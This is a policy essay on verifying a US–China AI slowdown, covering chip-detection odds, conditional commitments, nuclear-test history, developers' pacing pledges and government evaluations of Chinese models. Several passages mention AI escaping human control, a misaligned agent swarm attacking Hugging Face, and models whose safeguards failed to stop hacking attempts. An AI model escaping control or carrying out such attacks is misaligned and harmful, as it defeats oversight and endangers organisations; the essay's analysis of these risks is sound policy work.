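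The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is more optimistic. It describes a scenario, which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this plan, called Plan A, the two countries would move their chips to licensed sites that the other's auditors could visit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, largely through sales records and the size of data centres. The remaining 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. Many of these would probably be scattered among small owners and not in one secret project, but the number is large enough to matter. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects.

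Spies, whistleblowers and interviews could reveal what satellites miss. Intelligence agencies already do this work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects human intelligence to be ready for AI agreements in less than a year. An agreement could reward whistleblowers and protect them abroad. A larger project should be more likely to leak. If each person involved has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, a team of 20 has about an 18 percent chance of exposure, and a team of 200 about 87 percent. But these figures assume that people decide independently, and a government can select loyal staff or threaten their families. Moscow hid the size of its biological weapons programme for years, even though it had a huge staff.

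### When does cheating pay?

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation, but it does have to make cheating a bad bet. Let *d* be the chance of detection, *G* what China gains if it escapes and *L* what it loses if the United States catches it. Cheating does not pay when the chance of detection times the loss exceeds the chance of escape times the gain:

*dL* > (1 − *d*)*G*, or *d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

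With an invented gain of 60 and loss of 40, the chance of detection must exceed 60 percent.

Weak methods can pass this test together. If three independent methods each catch 30 percent of violations, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Together they catch about 66 percent, which is just enough to pass.

Baker and colleagues describe their methods as largely independent, but one trick could defeat several at once. Chip logs, network taps and power sensors cannot help at a site nobody has found. Suppose China has a 50 percent chance of hiding a site from all three methods, and each method catches 60 percent of violations if the site is not hidden. Each one still catches 30 percent overall, but together they catch only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47 percent, and cheating is worthwhile again. Satellites and disgruntled engineers are less likely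 to fail for the same reason, so a fourth sensor in the same data centre may add less than a good whistleblower programme.

Inspectors must also detect cheating before China benefits from it. If the three methods eventually catch 66 percent of violations, but only half of those before the forbidden model is finished, they catch only about 33 percent in time. Once the model is finished, China could copy it, and if the model gave it a decisive advantage, China might no longer fear punishment. Shavit proposes raising the alarm at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling chips throughout the year.

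The required chance of detection also depends on what China wants. Suppose being caught would cause China a loss of 40. If China sincerely wanted to reduce risk, it might value cheating at only 10, because it would fear what it was building, and a 20 percent chance of detection would deter it. If it expected to dominate the world, it might value cheating at 360, and deterring it would take a chance above 90 percent. The United States could reduce the required chance by raising the penalty. With a gain of 60, raising the loss from 40 to 140 would cut the required chance from 60 percent to 30 percent, provided Beijing believed that Washington would impose the penalty.

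American officials would also have to handle false alarms. Suppose China has a 5 percent chance of cheating in a given year, and inspectors would catch a violation 66 percent of the time but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when China complies. When an alarm sounds, the chance that China has cheated is 0.033 / (0.033 + 0.095), or about 26 percent. Punishing China at once would usually be a mistake, but ignoring the alarm would make the system worthless. An agreement would therefore need a second step to check alarms, such as an inspection at short notice.

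No technical test can settle how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how many inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. War on the Rocks points out that each side's number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks.

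### Should the United States wait for better tools?

The AI Futures Project wants governments to start early. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog that most of its staff tentatively agree with, Marsh argues that a deal would be harder to verify after two hostile countries had spent years producing chips. There would be more chips to find, and China would have made more of them itself. Scher and his co-authors add that large secret state-run AI sites probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them once they take superintelligence seriously.

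The number of missing chips could grow even if investigators stayed equally good at finding them. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year for three years, missing the same 1.5 percent would leave 2.4 million chips unaccounted for instead of 300,000. If frontier models also need eight times as many chips by then, a cheater would be no closer to overtaking an honest rival. But if a model of a certain size could escape human control, the extra chips would make it much easier to build that model in secret. Delay should therefore worry people who fear loss of control more than people who mainly fear losing the lead.

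There is also a case for patience. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* notes that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, later said it was 20 years too late to control them. It argues that he was wrong, because nuclear limits became possible once engineers had built ways to check them. Verification tools for AI may take less time to develop. Astral Codex Ten reports that technology to monitor Plan A's licensed sites could be ready in one to two years. A deal signed before then would depend heavily on inspectors and spies.

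Shavit also expected older chips without security features to matter less as faster ones replaced them. That would make waiting more attractive only if the new chips had such features. Chinese companies would have little reason to include them unless Beijing had already agreed to be inspected.

The two sides disagree less about preparation. Marsh wants Washington to start a chip registry now, using intelligence agencies abroad and existing legal powers at home. He would also fund equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, so that a deal wouldn't force AI companies to shut down their main source of revenue. The first agreement could cover only openness about AI progress and mutual checks on large data centres, with no cap on training. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated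 AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo supplied the sensors for the H200 experiment, so it has an obvious interest in the subject.

### What inspectors can't check

Better algorithms can undo a limit on compute even if no one hides a chip. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 100 in a little over six. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

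MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Another draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. Scher and his co-authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs, which would suggest forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 such mechanisms, but ranks them by informal judgement. All are likely to be weaker than counting chips, since a researcher can have an important idea without using a data centre.

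Verification would also miss most small covert projects. Baker and colleagues designed most of their system to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, but a group that modifies a copied model may need far fewer chips. Shavit deliberately leaves such work unmonitored, because policing it would mean watching what people do on their own computers.

Finally, inspectors can confirm how China has used its chips, but not why it is complying. If China had nothing to gain by cheating, it would comply whether it sincerely wanted to reduce risk or was only waiting until it was strong enough to leave, and the inspection records might look identical in both cases. Scher and his co-authors concede that a country that quit openly could move quickly because it would still have its chips, whereas dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might delay it by a decade or more. Under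 an agreement that left both in place, Washington would know that Beijing had expelled the inspectors, but might have only a few months to respond before China finished a dangerous model.

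## Can conditional commitments show what China intends?

Inspectors can tell Washington what China does with its chips, but not why. A *conditional commitment* is a promise to act, or to refrain from acting, that binds only if the other side does something specified. It might reveal a little more about China's motives, because it can require China to give something up. If American officials choose that concession well, a Chinese government that sincerely wants to reduce risk will make it, and one that professes concern only to gain a competitive advantage will not.

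### What an offer has to cost

Suppose the United States offers to hold back in some way if China takes a particular safety step. American restraint is worth 25 points to Beijing, but taking the step loses a sincere China 10 points and a rival 40 (the numbers are invented, as before). Accepting would leave a sincere China 15 points better off and a rival 15 points worse off, so only a sincere China accepts. Economists call such an offer *separating* because the two types of government respond differently.

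If the step costs a rival only 15, the rival also comes out ahead, by 10, and both types accept. Washington may be glad of the step, but it learns nothing about who took it. For an offer to be informative, its value has to lie between the two costs:

cost to a sincere China < value of American reciprocation < cost to a rival

A sincere China can lose less than a rival would from the same step because it values the safety the step brings. For example, a six-month delay in training a model might set either government back by 40 points in lost ground. A government that fears disaster values the added safety at 30 points, so its net loss is 10, while a rival places no value on that safety and loses the full 40.

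If the United States offers too much in return for a commitment, even an insincere China would accept, so acceptance would reveal little about its intentions. If the offer is too small, even a sincere China would refuse, and critics in Washington would probably treat the refusal as proof of bad faith. Nobody in Washington knows how much China would really give up by making the commitment, so several offers of different sizes would reveal more than a single large one.

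Such an offer tests whether Beijing will give something up, which isn't quite the same as whether it fears catastrophe. A government that saw little use for enormous models would lose little from a delay, whatever it thought about the risk. For most American purposes the difference hardly matters, since an agreement depends on what China will do.

### Kydd's risks and Osgood's small steps

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, works out when costly signals can build trust. His main result is that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The risk is that the other side accepts a concession and gives nothing back.

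Let *p* be Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States will reciprocate, *V* the value to China of the resulting cooperation, and *X* what China loses if Washington doesn't respond. China should take the step if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*X*. Suppose *V* is 40 for a sincere China and 15 for a rival. When *p* is 50 percent, a sincere China will risk up to 40 points and a rival up to 15, so a step that risks 25 would be a convincing signal because only a sincere China would take it. When *p* falls to 20 percent, the limits drop to 10 and just under 4. Neither type would then risk 25, but only a sincere China would risk 6, so in this example a smaller step can still show sincerity when Beijing trusts Washington less.

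Political scientists disagree about how far this holds in practice. Offensive realists think governments have to assume the worst about each other, which leads even peaceful ones into conflict. Others reply that a peaceful government can always find a signal that is risky enough to be credible but safe enough to send. To study this dispute, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on real players in a laboratory. Such experiments can show whether people follow the model's logic, but the players don't face the risk of losing a war.

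Kydd applies his theory to Gorbachev, whose concessions were large enough to change Western minds. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, which would have been a strange choice for a leader planning to attack western Europe.

The psychologist Charles Osgood had suggested starting much smaller. In October 1961 he told a Harvard peace group that every move in the Cold War produced a matching military reaction and "a psychological mirror image", according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961). He found this hopeful, because rivals who copied threats might also copy concessions. Earlier that year Moscow had released American airmen from an RB-47 reconnaissance plane it had shot down, and President John F. Kennedy had repeated that the US had ended U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union.

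Osgood called his method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. One country announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule, and invites a response without demanding one. If the other side responds, the first country takes a bigger step. If the other side doesn't, the first country can reverse the concession without major harm to its security, as the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains.

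By Kydd's standard, Osgood's opening steps involve too little sacrifice to reveal much, because a rival would match them just to look reasonable. But they give Beijing some evidence about Washington, which raises *p* and makes a more demanding test possible later. Suppose each American concession is worth 25 to Beijing, and a rival would lose 10, 20 and 40 by taking three successive steps in return. The rival takes the first two steps and refuses the third. By then the United States has made two concessions to a rival, so it matters that they were small.

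### Two halts to nuclear testing

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a test series. President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, and both countries stopped after two final Soviet tests in early November. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, an American ally, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

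On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a weapon two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion in history. A series that large takes long preparation, so Soviet scientists must have been preparing while their diplomats were still negotiating a permanent ban. The United States conducted an underground test within about two weeks but didn't resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. Kennedy said that spring that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

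Moscow may have been lying from the start, or it may have changed its mind because its quarrel with the West over Berlin had become a crisis, France was testing, and Soviet designers had new weapons to try. Either way, Washington had learned very little from almost three years of compliance about what Moscow would do once it had stronger reasons to test. The moratorium also had no agreed exit procedure, so neither side could rely on getting notice before the other resumed testing, and American laboratories had let their readiness to test decline.

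Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, announcing that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and on 2 July Khrushchev offered a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. The two countries and Britain signed it in August. The Belfer Center adds that the superpowers also made reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, in troops in central Europe and in the production of bomb material. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this the "Kennedy experiment", and it has been the standard success story for Osgood's method since.

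The episode is less useful as a test of Soviet intentions. Both countries had just finished large test series and could continue testing underground, so even a government still intent on competing might have accepted the same treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments eight months earlier, so it is hard to know how much the speech achieved. The halt was a reasonable risk mainly because the United States could detect an atmospheric test from abroad and kept its laboratories ready to resume testing.

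### If-then commitments

AI companies have their own kind of conditional promise, the *if-then commitment*, in which a dangerous capability triggers a safeguard. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, popularised the term. A developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will secure the model's weights and block such requests, or else stop work on the model. People who disagree about how soon models will be able to do this can still agree on the promise, because it requires little of the developer until then.

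Signing a conditional commitment is weak evidence of good intentions, because the trigger may never occur. If a pause would set a rival back 40 points, but the trigger has only a 10 percent chance of occurring while the agreement lasts, the expected loss from signing is 4 points. Any government would sign in return for something worth 25 points. American officials would learn a lot more if the trigger occurred and they could see whether a developer stopped as required.

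Anthropic's record shows how such a promise can weaken before that day comes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is reasonable for a developer that fears a less careful one will overtake it, and the United States and China would each take the same position in an assurance game if neither trusted the other. A Chinese official wondering how far to trust an American promise to slow down could fairly cite Anthropic's change.

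OpenAI has since proposed a more general version. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove that it had reliable protections for each level of capability before moving up to it, according to the Chinese-language UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. They suggest measuring capability by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Two hostile governments would find the comparison even harder, and they would need to agree on a measure before they could agree on a trigger.

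### The call to slow down and Beijing's reply

Employees of AI companies had already put their names to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" when Amodei took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says two things changed his mind about slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned swarm of agents could do. He proposed three steps:

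1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

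Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, which is roughly how Osgood would have begun. The third step came with a condition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted no slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei also wanted Washington to keep the chip controls and crack down on smuggling and remote access.

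Guo Jiakun, speaking for Beijing, complained of fearmongering when asked about this essay. His remarks in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) do not address how fast anyone should build AI. The Global Times did discuss the plan, calling it a "Cold War playbook". Days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation, which China's commerce ministry denied. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power.

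A conditional offer can show what China intends only if a sincere China and a rival would respond to it differently. Amodei had no authority to offer China anything, and the measures he wanted from Washington would have made China worse off, so the American half of the bargain was worth about zero to Beijing, or less. A sincere China and a rival would both have turned it down, so the refusal is almost no evidence of which one China is. In Hong Kong in December, the advisers who rejected a general slowdown had no American offer to consider either.

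In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic CEO Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but says developers need to slow down. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. It also won't use a new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days, although Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). He wants officials to have the power to block training or deployment when a model's safeguards don't match its abilities (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026), which would turn an if-then commitment into law.

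These steps may be too small a sacrifice to impress Beijing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that self-improving AI will need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six such waits would add 84 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access the companies promised, partly to keep intellectual property secret.

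Others suspect that the slowdown is good business. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it. UA.News reports that Reed Albergotti of Semafor thinks slower development suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, though a broker also recommended them that day. Altman says slowing down has done real competitive harm. Chinese analysts can't easily tell whether the slowdown is a sacrifice or a profitable choice, which makes it a poor signal.

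### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese developers have made safety promises too. Zhipu, a Beijing company, joined American and European developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to have safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and can't do.

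A rival could do most of this with little sacrifice. Any company that sells AI to banks needs a safety team and secure data, and the alliance's commitments set no level of danger at which a company must stop. Keeping the Seoul promise could require a large sacrifice, but each signatory, American companies included, chooses its own threshold and can set it high enough that it won't be reached for a long time.

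The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in July 2025 with a risk management framework it wrote with Concordia. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats, mass persuasion and loss of control. Developers must strengthen safeguards and restrict release if a model crosses a "yellow line", and suspend its development or deployment if it crosses a "red line". This is an if-then commitment that a government set on winning above all else would be very reluctant to carry out. But when the laboratory tested leading models that month, it found none beyond a red line, so the framework had not yet required any suspensions. It also doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

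These documents show that influential people in China think about the same dangers Americans do and can write rules that take effect under specified conditions. They can't show whether anyone would follow those rules when doing so required a sacrifice. How Chinese developers act is better evidence of that than the commitments they sign.

### Three offers that would reveal something

An informative American offer needs a trigger that both sides can recognise, a fixed duration and an exit that the United States can afford to use. Here are three possibilities, from the cheapest to the most demanding:

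| Offer | Trigger | What both countries do | Duration | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reports | An AI agent breaks into an outside organisation without instructions | Send a technical account within 72 hours and answer questions | One year, renewable | 30 days' notice, or at once if either hides an accident |
| Waiting period | A developer finishes a model that beats its country's previous best by an agreed margin | Keep that model out of work on its successors for 60 days | Two waits in each country | At once if either turns evaluators away |
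| Delay for computing | A model passes an agreed threshold for carrying out cyberattacks alone | Keep the weights private and train no successor until outside testers accept the safeguards | Six months | Either side may resume after a missed test |

A rival would probably accept the first offer, since it would lose little by reporting accidents that Americans would hear about anyway. The offer would mainly let Washington show that it keeps its word. But if Beijing reported a serious accident that it could easily have hidden, American officials should treat the report as some evidence that China takes the risk seriously.

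The waiting period looks like the best test of the three. A rival that is behind might hope to catch up by having AI systems improve each other, so it would be very reluctant to pause that work for even two months. A government that feared self-improving AI would have its own reasons to wait. Gao Wen is willing to restrict systems that rewrite their own goals, so he could also accept a similar limit.

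How much the United States would lose is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind. If China cheated through both waits and American progress stopped completely, the United States would lose four months of that lead. Progress wouldn't stop completely, because developers could still do research with their older models. ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American laboratories closely and copy their outputs and proven methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow China a little too.

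If the US waited, Chinese models could improve more slowly because their developers had less to copy. That would be convenient for Washington, but it complicates the test, because US officials might mistake the slowdown for restraint by Beijing. They would have to check whether developers had kept the new model out of their research, which would mean placing evaluators inside Chinese companies as well as American ones.

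In the third offer, Washington would also license a Chinese laboratory to rent a fixed amount of American computing power, month by month, as long as the laboratory kept to the terms. This would make the bargain worth more to Beijing and might persuade a sincere China to accept a painful delay. But companies short of chips might accept almost any delay in return for enough computing power, whatever their government intended. The amount would therefore have to be small for the offer to distinguish a sincere China from an insincere one.

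### Mimicry, broken promises and misleading refusals

A patient rival might accept a loss on a test to win trust it can exploit later. In the first example, a rival lost 15 points by accepting, but it would still accept if it expected to gain 20 by betraying the United States later. Washington can reduce this danger by never following a successful exchange with a concession much larger than the last. It also has to keep checking compliance, since the Soviet Union observed the nuclear test moratorium only until it was ready to test.

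Doubts about American reliability cause the opposite mistake. If Beijing thinks there is a chance *r* that Washington will keep its side of the deal, a reward of 25 is worth only 25*r*. A sincere China that loses 10 by taking its step will accept only if *r* is above 40 percent. Below that, it refuses, and Washington may mistake it for a rival.

Chinese officials can find plenty of reasons for a low estimate. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic, the company most associated with slowing down, had half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency working on offensive cyber operations. Washington could raise *r* by acting first when its part is small, or by writing larger promises into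 law so that a president can't quickly drop them.

American companies could also ignore a waiting period unless the law required them to observe it, and they may not be able to agree on one among themselves. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, because competitors who agree to do less can look like a cartel. But on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. With a clear law, the government could probably enforce a 60-day wait too.

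If a Chinese developer secretly broke the commitment to wait, Beijing might not know. American officials would therefore learn more about Beijing's intentions from how it responded when told about the breach than from the breach itself.

China might also refuse an offer for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. It might object to foreign evaluators, resent a new chip rule or distrust the president making the offer. Suppose an official thinks China is equally likely to be sincere or a rival, and expects a sincere China to accept an offer 60 percent of the time and a rival 10 percent. Her confidence that China is sincere should rise from 50 percent to about 86 percent if it accepts, or 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), and fall to about 31 percent if it refuses, or 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9).

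If relations were so bad that a sincere China would accept only 20 percent of the time and a rival 5 percent, acceptance would still raise her confidence to 80 percent, but a refusal would lower it only to about 46 percent. She should therefore read little into a refusal, at least until Washington has repeated the offer when relations are better.

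## How much is it worth to learn what Chinese AI developers do?

American officials can study what Chinese developers already do without offering Beijing anything. How much effort this deserves depends on whether the findings would change American policy.

The *value of information* is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. In the invented scores used earlier, all-out racing scores 60 with a sincere China and 50 with a rival, restraint on trust scores 90 and 10, and the hedge scores 80 and 45. An official who thinks the two cases equally likely would choose the hedge, with an expected value of 62.5. If she could first learn for certain which China she faced, she would choose restraint on trust with a sincere one and racing with a rival. Her expected value would then be (90 + 50) / 2, or 70, so certainty is worth 7.5 points to her.

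Without the hedge, her best choice if she didn't know China's intentions would be racing, at 55, and certainty about them would be worth 15. The hedge halves that value because it does fairly well in both cases.

### Evidence that changes no decision

Any evidence she gets will be imperfect. Suppose a sincere China has an 80 percent chance of showing some sign, such as careful safety testing, and a rival China has a 40 percent chance. If she sees the sign, her confidence that China is sincere rises from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 percent. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent. The hedge is the best choice anywhere between 20 and about 78 percent, so she chooses it either way, and the evidence is worth nothing for this decision.

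If only 10 percent of rivals would show the sign, her confidence rises to 89 percent when she sees it and falls to 18 percent when she doesn't. She switches to restraint on trust in the first case and to racing in the second, which raises her expected score from 62.5 to 65. The sign is therefore worth 2.5 points, a third of the value of certainty.

Weak signs can be worth more together. Two independent signs of the first kind are worth 0.9 points as a pair, although each alone is worth nothing. If both appear, her confidence reaches 80 percent, just enough to make restraint on trust the better choice. If neither appears, it falls to 10 percent and she races. Two statements drafted by the same ministry would not count as independent.

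If an official's only options were racing and restraint based on trust, they would gain four points from a single weak sign, because they would choose between the two based on it.

### Facts about practice and guesses about motive

Some facts about Chinese developers are useful even if they reveal nothing about intentions.

| What the United States could learn | Decision it could change | Why motives would stay unclear |
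|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the best models | Where to set a limit on training, and whether chip controls need changing | A small training run may mean caution or a shortage of chips |
| Gap to the American frontier | How long American developers can afford to wait or test | A country that is behind may be going as fast as it can |
| Testing before release | Which kinds of misuse to raise in talks | Companies also test to satisfy censors and customers |
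| Security of model weights | Whether to offer common standards against theft | Good security protects profits as well as the public |
| Use of AI inside the laboratories | Whether to propose a waiting period before new models help build their successors | A company may hold back because its models aren't good enough yet |
| State directives | Whether a promise from Beijing would bind companies | Officials can issue a rule and not enforce it |

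Learning how far China is behind in AI can help a US official make a better decision even if it doesn't change her view of Beijing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a four-month safety pause gains the United States 5 points if China is seven months behind and loses 15 if China is three months behind. An official who puts the chances at 70 and 30 percent expects to lose a point by pausing, so she doesn't pause. If she could measure the gap first, she would pause only if China was seven months behind, and would expect to gain 3.5 points.

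### What government testers have found

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has published several evaluations of Chinese ones. (It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence this autumn, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but its reports on Chinese models carry the old name.) In the first, published in September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. By the following spring, however, DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests (CAISI 2026).

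In the same evaluation, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine sets of tasks in five subjects, including two that developers shouldn't have been able to train on. To combine the results, it borrowed *item response theory* from school examinations. Each AI model gets an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

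A model whose ability matches a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability into a score, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

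The gap between the models was much larger in private testing. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with American models that were only two months old.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered safeguards. The model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

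CAISI's comparison is incomplete evidence of how careful Z.ai is, and its results could have explanations other than Chinese indifference to bioweapons. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, too little to pay for a large safety team. CAISI also ran the downloaded model on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service, while the American models had their developers' filters switched on. The downloaded version is the one that matters for terrorism, and a terrorist could remove its refusals anyway.

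Suppose Chinese developers are 60 percent likely to have weak safeguards if China is sincere and 80 percent likely if it is a rival. An official who starts at even odds and finds weak safeguards should lower her confidence that China is sincere to about 43 percent. She would still choose the hedge, but she would also know which safeguards to ask Chinese officials to fix.

Later that month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack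 ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a separate test of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

Kimi K3 still broke through the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no defenders, so a real company might have caught the attack, but a criminal can try many companies. Americans who need to protect hospitals should care more about that one success than about how far Kimi K3 trails the best American models.

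Other hacking tests rank the models differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that an Israeli security firm built new web applications with hidden flaws and tested how well seven models could find them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws, the most of any model, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was the only one to find every flaw at least once. Both results could be right, because the firm tested no Anthropic models and finding flaws in a web application is a different task from taking over a browser.

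### How far behind is China?

There are several other estimates of the gap. Epoch AI compares the best models from each country on an index of many tests. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own technical paper. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate based on LiveBench, a public ranking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, has the most recent estimate.

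| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | V4 Pro with American models on nine sets of tasks |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months overall and 4 in hacking | GLM-5.2 with older American models of similar ability |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | The best models from each country |
| DeepSeek, in CFR | 3 to 6 months | V4 with the best American models |
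| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | 3 percent of the score | V4.1 Flash with Anthropic's best model on LiveBench |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | 6 to 7 months, perhaps growing to 9 | GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, plus a forecast |

Unlike the other estimates, the 3 percent figure measures a gap in points rather than time. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, but scores like these can bunch together, as the mathematics results show. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence called this gap a record low. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware expected the gap to widen because of the new rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. Reuters had reported that Zhipu was delaying new models for lack of chips.

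Most of these estimates depend on when companies release their models. ChinaTalk points out that American labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It would therefore add about two months to the American lead. A secret Chinese model would not show up in any of the estimates.

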